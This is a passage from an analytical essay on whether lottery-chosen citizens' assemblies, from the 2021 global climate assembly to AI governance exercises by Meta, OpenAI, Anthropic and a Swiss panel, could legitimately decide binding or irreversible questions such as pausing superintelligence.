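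One evaluator watched translators reduce people's long remarks to a single sentence, leaving out stories and nuance. An assembly member from East Asia said their translator could not fully convey their ideas and emotion. In the most serious case, a member from South Asia who understood Hindi told the evaluators that a man translating for a woman had given opinions "which were not the words of that lady".

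That is one person's account, and it came to light because another member happened to understand what the woman had said. But there may have been other cases. Facilitators told Morán and colleagues that they worried about translators and hosts who relayed answers members had not given or tried to influence the discussion. Some facilitators corrected translations themselves. Nobody counted how often such problems occurred, so we can't tell how much they affected the declaration.

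Fluent English speakers had other advantages. They could respond at once while everyone else waited for the translation, and some of those waiting found this intimidating. For the session comparing COP26 with their declaration, members received a spreadsheet with automatic translations. An English-speaking member objected that the exercise was unfair to people who had been unable to follow the conference in the English-language news. The facilitator then gave the group more time and let them answer later by text message.

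### One clause with two meanings

Suppose a future assembly votes on this clause: "No country may release insects carrying a gene drive unless every country they could reach has agreed." A tired translator tells one member that no country *should* release such insects unless the countries they could reach have been *consulted*.

The English clause gives each of those countries a veto, while the translated one only advises governments to talk to their neighbours. The member votes yes and explains that countries ought to respect each other. The notetaker records this reason, which fits both versions, so the editors see nothing wrong. The error could matter in a close vote. If a proposal passed by 55 to 45, but five supporters had misunderstood it in this way and would have opposed the real clause, it would not have had a majority. In 2021, a mistake in one shared Chinese text could have affected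 all 18 members from China.

Governments have fought over such differences. In 1889 Ethiopia and Italy signed the Treaty of Wuchale. In the Amharic version, the Ethiopian emperor could use Italy's help in dealing with other powers, but in the Italian version he had agreed to use it. Italy claimed on this basis that Ethiopia was its protectorate, and the dispute led to a war that Ethiopia won in 1896. In 2015 the final draft of the Paris Agreement had "shall" in a sentence about rich countries' emission targets where American negotiators expected "should". They noticed, and officials changed the word before governments adopted the treaty. Large delegations have lawyers who read every line, but most members of the 2021 assembly had only a host and perhaps a translator.

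Before voting on a clause, an assembly could test it by asking members, each in their own language, how it applies to a concrete case. For example, may country A release the insects if country B, where they would spread, says no? If the answers differ between languages, the text isn't ready. This test would catch the mistake above, but only if somebody thought to ask about that case.

### Changing the agenda, the experts and the groups

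Curato and colleagues recommend giving more people a say in the agenda but leave open how to do this globally. After COP26, the 2021 members chose three topics themselves (awareness and education, monitoring and enforcement, and the energy transition), and some recorded presentations for the others. But by then they had spent weeks with the organizers' materials and had already approved the first version of their declaration. A separate council chosen by lottery, like the one in Ostbelgien, could set the question before an assembly began, though somebody would still have to brief the council.

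Opposing experts would help members assess the evidence, especially if each side could choose its own speakers and criticize the briefing before members read it. The 2021 committee seems to have had no major disagreements over its information booklet, which suggests that it would have benefited from a critic. The evaluators also propose teaching members how to question experts and giving each group a researcher who can look up answers. It is hard to decide which views count as a side. Equal time for someone who denies that the climate is changing would mislead members about the science, but an organizer with the power to exclude such speakers could also exclude serious opponents.

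Groups whose members share a language would need less translation. The evaluators suggest using them for some sessions, with translators reporting the conclusions to everyone else. But participants would hear less from people in other parts of the world, and hearing from them is much of the point of a global assembly. In 2021 the organizers mixed cultures within each group as far as time zones allowed. People from one country may also share blind spots or a fear of their government, and speakers of less common languages might have no group to join.

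The organizers of the 2026 assembly changed the question to cover both the causes and the impacts of climate change, which left more room for adaptation. They also asked "what changes, if any", which allowed members to answer that none were needed. The planned sessions on trade-offs, including ways of limiting harm, covered topics that the 2021 groups had rarely explored in depth.

Other features stayed much the same. The Global Citizens' Assembly linked the topic to Brazil's climate presidency and developed the question before the members met. Community hosts were still responsible for translation, now with support from regional partners. Members had 42 hours of sessions, down from 68. Diverse selection, strong facilitation and structured dialogue may bring different views into the discussion, as the Global Citizens' Assembly says, but members of the 2021 assembly disagreed very little even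 though it also had a diverse membership and experienced facilitators.

### Professional interpreters and translation software

The European Union has the most experience with multilingual assemblies. *Do Multilingual Citizens' Assemblies Work?* (Pope, 2026) describes a panel Pope observed in Brussels in late 2025, where 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member countries discussed fairness between generations. Professional interpreters worked in all 24 official languages. Each small group kept the same dozen or so members throughout and used only three or four languages. Pope advises DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, and he clearly liked what he saw, but his account makes a good case that people can deliberate across languages if the interpreting is good enough. One interpreter said that interpretation makes it harder to interrupt, so people have to hear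 each other out.

The EU spends about €1.5 million on each panel, and an official told Pope that interpretation costs no more than travel or accommodation. Cost therefore doesn't justify using untrained translators for a permanent decision. Finding interpreters would be harder than paying them, since the world has more than 7,000 languages and few of them have professionals who also work in English. DemocracyNext's *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly* reports that one member relied on a partner to translate between French and Turkish, even though the assembly had technological support and was held in a single Luxembourg city.

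EU panels also meet in person for two of their three weekends. Heidi Rannik, an Estonian interpreter, thinks the online weekend suits presentations but doesn't really work when people have to propose changes to a document on a screen. Both global assemblies did all their drafting online.

The EU's designers tried to avoid the classroom problem by giving experts a smaller role. Pieter Vanhuysse, a political scientist who advised the panel, thought it could have gone deeper and was surprised by how little members discussed the trade-offs over pensions and the retirement age. With fewer lectures, members have more freedom to set their own priorities, but they may also miss the hardest choices.

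Each of the panel's groups worked on a master text in English, which software instantly translated into four other widely spoken languages while interpreters covered the rest. According to Pope, the software's translations are worse for languages with fewer speakers. Rannik recalls a translation that turned foot-and-mouth disease into "football and infantry". Interpreters have an interest in finding such mistakes, and the software keeps improving. A comic error does little harm because everyone notices it, but readers could miss "consulted" in place of "agreed" because the sentence would still make sense. Such errors are likely to be most common in small languages, whose speakers would also have the most trouble finding someone to check the text.

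AI could also take over some of the work that editors did in 2021. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system that drafted a group statement from people's written opinions and revised it based on their criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They were all in Britain, so the study didn't test translation. A statement may also please everyone because it is vague, which is a serious fault in a binding rule.

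In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee had ten AI models summarize scientific papers and found that the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain overly broad generalizations. Today's models are stronger, and summarizing a discussion is a different task, but a summary that drops a qualification could still change a clause.

Software could reduce this risk by linking every sentence of a draft to the comments behind it, as the 2021 editors did by hand, and by letting members hear the original recordings. Two separate systems could translate each clause, and a human could check any differences. These changes would improve on 2021, but someone would still have to choose the systems and write their instructions, and members would need an independent body to report errors to.

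### Better than the alternatives

Dryzek, who had helped propose a global assembly in 2011, replied to such criticisms in his foreword to the evaluation. He argues that we should compare the Global Assembly with the other ways citizens can take part in global governance, as well as with an ideal of equality and justice. He considers all of those other ways highly problematic. The UN's public consultations on its 2015 development goals were, in his view, haphazard and had little effect. International campaign groups do valuable work, but they don't resemble the world's population, and organizations from richer countries dominate them. Compared with these alternatives, he writes, the Global Assembly "has a lot going for it".

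This is a good defence of the assembly as an adviser. Ordinary diplomacy has many of the same faults. Governments argue over agendas, much informal drafting takes place in English, and small delegations can't attend every meeting. If a UN body will hear from campaigners and consultants anyway, it would do well to hear from a hundred people chosen by lottery, even if their briefing was one-sided.

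The defence is much weaker for permanent decisions. The consultations and campaign groups in Dryzek's comparison have no power to bind anyone, so doing better than they do justifies only a bigger advisory role for an assembly. To justify binding power, an assembly would have to do as well as treaty-making, in which governments can take the final text home, have their own lawyers and translators study it, and refuse to ratify it.

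Dryzek also points out that nobody gets an institution exactly right the first time, and that the founders of the United Nations learned from the failures of the League of Nations. They could apply those lessons because the League's design was not permanent. The 2021 assembly barely discussed adaptation, and if it had made an irreversible decision, later assemblies could not have corrected it.

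## What deliberations on AI have decided, and who was bound

An AI company can change how its system behaves within weeks, without waiting for a treaty or a parliament. It can therefore follow the public's advice on that behavior far more easily than governments could follow the advice of the two global assemblies. Several companies have asked the public for such advice since 2023, but each kept the final decision for itself.

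### The companies' experiments of 2023

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, held a Community Forum on generative AI. It was an online deliberative poll of 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, which together have about 8% of the world's population. Participants discussed how chatbots should treat users. After deliberating, majorities would let a chatbot use past conversations or imitate a human manner, as long as users knew about it. Meta wanted the results to inform its products but had no duty to follow them.

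Through its Democratic Inputs programme, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave, and expected each team to try its method on at least 500 people. One team held rounds of online discussion with Americans to write rules for how a chatbot should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars, and about three-quarters of participants supported the final rules. OpenAI had said at the start that it did not intend the results to be binding, at least for the time being.

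Anthropic ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that promotes public participation in decisions about technology. About 1,000 Americans, roughly representative of the adult population, wrote 1,127 proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals online. Anthropic turned the popular proposals into a "constitution", a written list of principles for training a model, and used it to train a research model. About half of the ideas also appeared in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written.

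Each participant voted on an average of about 34 statements, or 3% of the total, and nobody voted on the finished text. The organizers looked for statements that different groups of voters could all accept, so they dropped divisive ones, such as those on whether an AI should put the common good above individual liberty. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to do something irreversible, because people may well be divided on that.

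### Surveys and online voting since then

OpenAI's next exercise, which it called collective alignment, was simpler. More than 1,000 people from different countries ranked possible answers to sensitive requests and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared these with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and reported in August 2025 that people mostly agreed with it. Where they didn't, staff drafted changes, then adopted some and postponed or rejected others. Participants answered an unusually detailed survey, but they did not study evidence together or argue with one another.

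The Collective Intelligence Project has run Global Dialogues since 2024. In each round, roughly 1,000 people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI online, write comments and vote on other people's comments. Repeated rounds show how opinion changes, which a single assembly can't do. But the organizers have no power over AI companies or laws, so they can only publish the answers and hope someone acts on them.

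Names such as "dialogue" and "community assembly" make it hard to tell what took place. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* distinguishes brief conversations within a community, longer and more structured community assemblies, and citizens' assemblies, which are the most formal. The three also differ in recruitment, preparation and output. For a mandate, the important difference is who writes the conclusion. The organizers of a survey group the answers and decide what follows from them, whereas members of a citizens' assembly can reject the organizers' wording.

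Public deliberation can influence policy without a citizens' assembly. In 2025 the UK's Department for Education commissioned classroom discussions about generative AI, which gathered the views of more than 1,000 students over six weeks. The students stressed the importance of keeping relationships between students and teachers. According to Davies's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the discussions led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools. The method probably mattered less than the fact that the department that asked for the advice also wrote the standards.

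### Forty people in Lausanne

A few exercises on AI come much closer to the standard form. In 2023, a People's Panel of 11 members of the British public followed the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom for four days, questioned experts who had attended and wrote recommendations. Belgium convened 60 randomly selected residents to discuss AI in 2024, while it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. The best documented exercise comes from Switzerland.

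The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organized a citizens' assembly on AI with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Switzerland's statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses in the French-speaking part of the country. Of the people invited by letter, 734 filled in a questionnaire, and 177 of those were willing to attend for four days, about 2.5% of everyone invited. A weighted lottery chose 40 of the volunteers.

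The lottery corrected some of the bias among volunteers. University graduates made up 44% of those who answered the questionnaire, 49% of the volunteers and 38% of the assembly. People on the political right made up 11% of respondents, 7% of volunteers and 8% of the assembly. But the assembly had 40 members, so one person is 2.5% of it, and even a perfect random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 points.

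The members' task was to identify the most important issues that AI raises and propose what to do about them. Over two weekends in November 2025, they heard experts and two members of the national parliament, narrowed eight groups of issues to five, and edited their proposals together. By the report's count, they made 20 proposals. Members wanted a new federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human-made work, and an independent body to audit ethical compliance.

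They also asked for lasting public funding for AI research, and named EPFL, which had convened, hosted and helped to fund the assembly, among the possible recipients. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center helped organize the assembly and gave expert presentations on both of the first two days. On average, members viewed AI more favourably at the end than at the start.

This doesn't show that anyone manipulated the members. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and an outside association, Demoscan, designed and ran the process. In the survey beforehand, 57% of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, while 10% trusted technology companies. Members may therefore have wanted to fund universities anyway. But a body that claimed a mandate would need a host with less to gain from its recommendations.

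Nobody had to act on the proposals, which the organizers called a "working basis" for academic, institutional and political reflection. The proposals dealt mainly with things Swiss institutions could do themselves. Before the assembly, 63% of survey respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems could become too powerful or uncontrollable. In their preamble, the members called for limits on AI's power to make decisions on its own, but none of their proposals would stop or delay the building of such systems.

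### How much power the conveners gave up

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for comparing such exercises. Its Democracy Levels describe how much power a "unilateral authority", such as a company or regulator that can decide alone, has handed to a democratic process. The idea comes from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, which describe how much of the driving a human has handed over.

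At Level 0 the authority decides everything. At Level 1 a democratic process informs the authority, which interprets the result as it likes. At Level 2 participants produce a complete decision that takes effect by default, but the authority may change or veto it under rules fixed in advance. At Level 3 the authority can refuse only what is infeasible or outside the agreed subject. At Level 4 these binding processes start automatically when some condition is met, so the authority can't avoid a question by never asking it. At Level 5 a system of democratic bodies with checks on each other, rather than the authority, decides when and how the processes take place.

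Ovadya and colleagues consider Collective Constitutional AI an arguable move from Level 0 to Level 1. It would have been at Level 0 if Anthropic's staff had written the constitution themselves. The public's principles shaped a research model, and one clause was used to train a model that Anthropic released. Anthropic had not promised in advance how many of the principles it would adopt.

To reach Level 2, Anthropic would have needed to set its rules for merging, rewording and rejecting statements before anyone voted. For example, it could have promised to adopt every principle with 75% support unless the principle was illegal or failed a published safety test. Principles that met these conditions would then have gone into the model by default, whether or not Anthropic's staff liked them. A binding commitment to adopt the results would have brought it to Level 3. At Level 4, Anthropic would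 have to repeat the process before every major release, and at Level 5, an independent public body could decide when and how to repeat it.

Giving Collective Constitutional AI more power would not have made it a better process. Ovadya and colleagues judge quality separately from power, using criteria such as whether participants are representative and well informed, whether they deliberate, and whether the process can withstand manipulation. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI had no period of study and wrote short statements alone, so binding Anthropic to the result would have been risky. Meta's Oversight Board is at Level 4 for its rulings on individual posts because Meta has to follow them, but its membership was not designed to represent the public.

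| Exercise | Kind of process | Duty to act | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's Community Forums | Deliberative polls | None | 1 |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs, 2023 | Ten experiments with different methods | None | 1 at most |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Online proposals and voting | None | 0 to 1 |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | Survey with rankings and written reasons | None | 1 |
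| Global Dialogues, since 2024 | Repeated surveys with online voting | None | Convener has no power to hand over |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | Citizens' assembly | None | Convener has no power to hand over |

Ovadya and colleagues assigned levels to Meta's forums and Collective Constitutional AI. The other levels in the table are based on their definitions. The Swiss assembly has no level because a university has no power over Swiss law to give away. It was the only exercise in the table whose members had to agree on a text, and its convener had the least power to offer them.

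The scale measures only what the convener gives up, which is an important limit for a global decision. If Anthropic moved to Level 5, its competitors would be as free as before. Anthropic itself might not stay bound, because directors can reverse a company's promise unless it is in a contract or charter that they can't change alone. Ovadya and colleagues therefore ask both whether an authority has said it will bind itself and whether it legally and technically can.

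They also separate how much power a decision carries from how long it lasts. A Level 3 decision could bind a company for two years, for example, or until a model passes some test. An authority can therefore give up a lot of power without making anything permanent, and this seems the right way to begin. A company could also make an irreversible decision after only consulting people at Level 1.

DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* reports a speaker's more basic doubt about whether deliberative processes can provide real oversight of the organizations that commission them, or are only a sophisticated way for those organizations to seek legitimacy. At Level 1 it is hard to tell the difference. If OpenAI adopts only the suggestions it likes, outsiders can't know whether the public influenced it or merely agreed with it.

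### Five designs for a global assembly

In 2024, Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* set out five options for involving people worldwide. The options differ a lot in the kind of authority they could support.

Citizens could review AI summits and scientific reports, as the People's Panel did on a small scale in 2023. Members could judge whether officials had answered the questions that mattered to the public, but they would always be responding to an agenda set by others.

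An independent global assembly on AI would most resemble the climate assembly of 2021. It could raise subjects that governments and companies avoid, but because it would be independent, no one would have agreed to respond to it.

The report's third option is a series of distributed dialogues, in which groups around the world discuss AI separately. This could involve far more people than one assembly, including those with no internet connection. But local organizers would recruit many of the participants, and someone would have to combine hundreds of different conclusions, so it would be hard to say what they had all jointly decided.

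An online process would let large numbers of people contribute and vote, much as in Collective Constitutional AI. It would be quick and cheap, but probably the weakest basis for a serious commitment because most people would take part only briefly.

The last option is to put AI questions to deliberative bodies that already exist. Brussels is doing something similar with its climate assembly. The assembly's fourth round was planned for autumn 2026, with about 65 residents discussing responsible and sustainable digital technology (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). Their recommendations go to the regional government, so unlike most of the global proposals, they have a clear recipient with the power to act.

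### A citizens' track at the United Nations

More recent plans try to connect several of these designs. At the Geneva Graduate Institute on 7 July 2026, campaigners launched a proposal for a Citizens' Track on AI. The launch was an official side event of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Connected by Data (2026) lists the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Iswe Foundation among the co-organizers, so some of the same people are behind this proposal and the climate track.

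According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*, the track needs engagement from above by global institutions, community assemblies from below, and "docking points" to connect them. A docking point is a fixed place where an institution has to take in what citizens have concluded. In his submission to the Dialogue, Davies wanted a transnational assembly on AI to use docking points such as input to the agenda before a meeting and a slot on the agenda itself. He also asked for a standing mechanism to track how public input had shaped the discussions.

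Davies, Field Reid and colleagues (2026), in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, believe that participation could cut through "geopolitical and corporate gridlock". That seems too optimistic, given the 2021 climate assembly's limited impact. They have better evidence that ordinary people can take part in technical discussions. Connected by Data published a case book with more than 80 examples of public participation in AI, and the Swiss members, presumably few of them experts, wrote concrete policies in four days.

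Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* puts the total at more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. The UN lists four areas of emerging agreement from the co-chairs' summary: the promise and risks of AI, the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. A citizens' track is not among them. The closest thing is a call for "multistakeholder engagement", which normally covers companies, researchers and campaign groups, and which gives governments no obligations to a lottery-chosen assembly.

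The campaign will have another chance at an agenda slot in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its organizers held workshops in September 2026 to design a toolkit for community assemblies, according to Citizens' Track on AI. A slot would be progress, but the assembly would still be far from binding anyone. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes an annual meeting for sharing good practice and encouraging common approaches. The assembly would advise a forum that makes no rules, and the forum's members would still have to regulate the companies in their own countries.

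It might also be hard to find out what happened to the advice. *Governing AI Together*, Global Network Initiative's summary of a meeting of 180 people in Geneva the day after the Dialogue, includes the concern that UN processes on AI are not transparent about how outside contributions affect the outcome.

### The case for local assemblies

Some of the strongest criticism of a global assembly on AI comes from supporters of citizens' assemblies. In *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Stefaan Verhulst and Claudia Chwalisz (2025) would rather spend the money locally and regionally. Verhulst co-founded GovLab, a research group on public decision-making. Chwalisz runs DemocracyNext and helped design the permanent assemblies in Paris and Ostbelgien.

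They argue that a global assembly has nobody to carry out its decisions, because "there is no public authority with teeth" at that level. They also think global bodies produce vague texts, such as the seven-clause declaration of the 2021 climate assembly. They find it hard to name any concrete impact it had beyond the experience of the participants.

Verhulst and Chwalisz think local assemblies can draw on knowledge of how people will use AI in a particular hospital, school or city. People can watch the process and see its results, which builds trust. A community that helps write the rules is more likely to accept them, and officials can work with residents over time. GovLab's database has 153 examples of local AI governance. Verhulst and Chwalisz suggest regional assemblies, assemblies on EU policy, AI training for local people and data rules that suit local customs. They still want a global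 layer that grows out of local work.

Davies proposes that communities decide what they can at the lowest possible level, a principle called subsidiarity, while a global "governance floor" covers actions only global bodies can take. Local discussions would also supply a global assembly with evidence. The Global Coalition for Inclusive AI, which supports the Citizens' Track, is planning deliberative polls in more than 100 countries, which could show whether people in different places agree on what the floor should cover.

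Each side is right about different decisions. A town can decide whether its schools should use chatbots and reverse that decision next year, but it can't decide whether the world should have an AI system that no one can control. Verhulst and Chwalisz give good reasons to expect a global assembly to fail at making policy, but those reasons don't make a local assembly any better at the decisions that most need a worldwide mandate.

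For those decisions, "local" can also mean somewhere very powerful. Several of the leading AI companies have their headquarters in or near San Francisco. If California created a citizens' assembly with power over state law, its members could bind those companies, which 100 people drawn from the whole world could not do. But Californians are about 0.5% of humanity, and everyone else would live with the consequences. The global assembly would have a better claim to speak for the people affected, though it would be far less likely to change anything.

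### Strong public buy-in

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that people could develop it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included prominent AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

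The statement sensibly asks for public consent before a step that may be irreversible, because a ban can be lifted later but a system that escapes human control may be impossible to recall. It does not specify which public must agree, how large a majority is needed or how to measure agreement.

There are plenty of opinion polls on AI, but Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only a broad indication of how the public might judge different proposals. Davies cites a 2025 KPMG survey in which 70% of people across dozens of countries thought AI regulation was necessary. But most people have never had to think about what they would want in return for accepting superintelligence, or who should own it.

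Endorsements by organizations are another possible measure. Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, include trade unions, religious groups and AI campaigners. These endorsements show that concern extends well beyond the technology industry, but they don't show what people outside those organizations think.

An assembly could specify the conditions for public buy-in. Members might agree to development only if inspectors from several countries could shut a system down, for example, or if some of its profits went to people who lost their jobs. They could also reject development under any conditions. Members would be best placed to decide questions of value, since the signatories' other condition leaves the judgment about safety to scientists. But questions of safety and value would overlap in practice. If scientists agreed that the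 risk of catastrophe was 1%, members would still have to decide whether that was low enough.

Sampling error would not be a serious obstacle for a large enough assembly. Suppose strong buy-in means the support of two-thirds of humanity, and organizers require 700 votes from a perfect random sample of 1,000. If exactly two-thirds of people were in favour, the proposal would reach 700 votes only about one time in 70. If 75% were in favour, it would almost always pass. The main difficulties would be those that affected the climate assemblies, including who volunteers and who supplies the evidence, since the companies that know most about AI systems also have the most to gain from approval.

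The Effective Altruism Forum post *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* suggests a narrower role. An assembly would first set out the values that should guide decisions about AI, and would later review whether institutions had respected them. Experts and officials would handle the technical details, secret information and emergencies in between. This division of labour is good for most policy, but for superintelligence the review would have to come before anyone built the system, because finding out afterwards that a company had ignored the public's values would be of little use. One assembly could set the conditions years in advance, and a new one could check whether developers had met them before any government lifted the ban.

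Even if both assemblies carefully considered a permanent commitment and approved it, their approval would only be evidence of public buy-in, because nearly everyone would still have had no part in the decision. A refusal would be easier to defend, because a developer could hardly claim strong public buy-in after 1,000 people from around the world had studied the question for months and said no, and later assemblies could still reconsider it.

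### Who would have to comply

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) propose a global assembly independent of governments and AI companies, which they argue could help slow the development of the most advanced systems. Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister. They wrote shortly after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had said that the industry should pace itself. They argue that the companies can't simply agree to slow down because the United States and China each fear that the other would pull ahead.

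They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a parable from Rousseau. The hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can leave at any time to catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so hunters leave only when they stop trusting the others to stay.

An assembly might help by making each country more confident that its rival will slow down. Suppose that slowing down together is worth 10 to each of two countries, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A country should then slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. If both governments put that chance at 50%, they race. If an assembly raised their estimates to 70%, both would slow down without either forcing the other.

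But suppose that racing against a rival who has slowed down is worth 12, because the winner gains a lasting military advantage. Then each country does better by racing even if it is certain the other will slow down, so reassurance won't help. The argument for an assembly depends a lot on which description is correct. Landemore and Tang think the race is a stag hunt, since a temporary lead is worth little if it might ruin everyone, including the leader. Some officials in Washington and Beijing probably think the winner would gain a lasting advantage.

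If it is a stag hunt, governments need both a way to check on each other and what Landemore and Tang call a witness credible to all parties. An assembly can't do the checking, because that takes inspectors with access to computers and company records. Its members could be witnesses to what the public wants, if both governments believed them. American officials might doubt that Chinese members could speak freely, and Chinese officials might suspect an assembly with mostly Western organizers and funders.

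For a no to take effect, both governments would have to enforce it on companies in their own countries, and other countries with enough money and computing power would have to do the same. Most advanced AI chips come from TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on machines made by ASML in the Netherlands, so the Taiwanese and Dutch governments could do more to enforce a ban than most UN members. Models that developers publish for anyone to download would be harder to control, because nobody can take back the copies. As training gets cheaper, more people would have to comply.

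A yes would be much easier to carry out than a no. One company with enough chips could act on a yes, perhaps irreversibly, and point to the assembly when people objected. A no would keep the question open only if everyone able to build the system cooperated. Companies would have good reason to welcome an assembly that might say yes, and the organizers would have good reason to settle beforehand what a company may do with that answer.

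## Whether those who were not chosen accept the result, and whether it would be repeated

A company that cites an assembly's approval as public consent assumes that people outside the assembly accept the decision and that another assembly would have made the same one. Either assumption can be true without the other, since the public might accept a result that was a fluke or reject one that every assembly would reach.

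A decision is more likely to last when most people accept it, and their acceptance is some evidence that they consent to it. But acceptance doesn't show that the assembly had the authority to decide, any more than correctly predicting people's votes gives someone the right to cast them. People also put up with decisions because they are afraid or have never heard of them.

Acceptance can also fade. All but two of the 48 American states eventually ratified the constitutional ban on alcohol that took effect in 1920, but the country repealed it in 1933. Congress could not have learned from a survey in 1920 how voters would feel 13 years later.

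### Whether people want assemblies to decide

In Germany, most people would rather have assemblies advise than decide. Goldberg and Bächtiger (2022), in *Catching the ‘Deliberative Wave’?*, asked 2,039 residents to choose between imaginary citizens' forums in six pairs. The forums varied at random in nine features, including size, membership and what happened to their conclusions, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature changed a forum's chance of being picked. Respondents had first watched a short video about such forums and read arguments for and against the main design choices, so their answers were probably more than snap reactions.

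Respondents preferred forums that advised politicians or sent proposals to a referendum over forums that made binding decisions. They liked random selection, large groups, clear majorities and a mix of citizens and politicians. The global assembly of 2026 would do well on selection and majorities but badly on size. Respondents were less keen on a forum about cryptocurrency than on one about cutting emissions. Goldberg and Bächtiger suggest that people may doubt whether ordinary citizens can handle a highly technical subject. If so, they may have the same doubt about a forum on AI.

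Pilet, Bol and colleagues (2023), in *Public support for deliberative citizens’ assemblies selected through sortition*, asked about 14,000 people in 15 Western European countries whether it was a good idea to let randomly selected citizens make decisions instead of politicians. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average answer was 4.32. About 18% of respondents chose 0, a "very bad idea", and 6% chose 10. Since the question described citizens replacing politicians, the answers may understate support for a single binding assembly alongside a parliament.

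Support was higher among people with less education, people who found politics too complicated, and people with a low opinion of those in power. Pilet and colleagues point out that these are roughly the opposite of the people who usually agree to take part. In the German experiment, people dissatisfied with democracy objected less to binding forums than satisfied people did, but most were indifferent between binding and advisory ones. Distrusting politicians therefore doesn't necessarily mean wanting randomly selected citizens to govern instead.

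Northern Ireland is an exception. Survey research there found public support for letting a citizens' assembly make decisions, even among people who disagreed with its decision. Support was weaker among people with strong ideological views. Northern Ireland's elected politicians opposed giving an assembly that power but were more willing to hear its recommendations.

### How the losing side reacts

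People who get the outcome they want consider almost any procedure fair. In Germany, respondents were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to support a forum if its conclusion matched their own opinion. Only the forum's size had as large an effect.

Pilet and colleagues tested the same point by telling half of their respondents what share of their compatriots held various opinions on European integration, immigration and social benefits. On the first two subjects, people who learned that most others agreed with them became somewhat keener on letting an assembly decide. On social benefits, support rose with the popularity of a person's opinion in both groups, perhaps because people already had a fair idea of what others thought. Moving from the least to the most popular opinion raised support by about a third of a point on immigration and 1.4 points on social benefits. The effects are modest,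 but they suggest that some support depends on expecting to win.

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, therefore studied only people on the losing side. They asked 1,309 Irish citizens whether the state should pay every adult €200 a week in place of most welfare benefits. Each person then read a made-up story in which the decision went against them. The stories varied in whether parliament or a referendum decided, and in whether a citizens' assembly had first made a recommendation. Participants then rated how willing they were to accept the decision, from 0 to 10.

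| Who made the final decision | No assembly | Assembly recommended the same decision | Assembly recommended the opposite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parliament | 5.5 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Referendum | 6.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 |

Holding a referendum made more difference than holding an assembly. When parliament decided, losers were more willing to accept its decision if an assembly had reached the same conclusion. If the assembly had taken their side and parliament had overruled it, they were about as willing as if there had been no assembly. The gaps in the referendum row are too small to rely on. Assemblies increased acceptance mainly among people who had little trust in politicians.

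The assembly did not make the final decision in any of these stories, so the experiment better supports using an assembly alongside a parliament or referendum than in place of one. A later parliament could also change the welfare scheme that respondents were judging. Someone who gives such a decision a 7 might give a permanent one a much lower score.

Governments may do harm by convening an assembly and then ignoring it. Van Dijk and Lefevere (*Can the use of minipublics backfire?*) found in an experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium that support for the political system was lower when the government rejected an assembly's advice than when it had never asked for any. Germann and colleagues found no such damage in Ireland, but they measured reactions to one decision rather than general political support. On the Belgian evidence, a global assembly could make people who hear about it more cynical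 if nobody adopts its recommendations.

Many people who are not chosen may not accept the result. In Brussels, 336 people accepted an invitation to join a citizens' panel on transport but did not get one of its 40 seats, and they did not follow its work. If even volunteers lose interest, a lack of protest after a global assembly would be very weak evidence that people accepted the result.

Graham (2026), in *Deliberative, Representative, or Both?*, compared citizens' assemblies with five other sources of advice in an experiment with 2,376 people and 42 policy issues. People saw decisions as more legitimate when an assembly had advised on them than when no one had, but advice from experts and written consultations increased legitimacy more. Advice of any kind improved people's view of decisions made by parliament, but not of those made by referendum. People who disliked the policy thought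 better of the process when decision-makers had taken advice, but were no more willing to accept the outcome.

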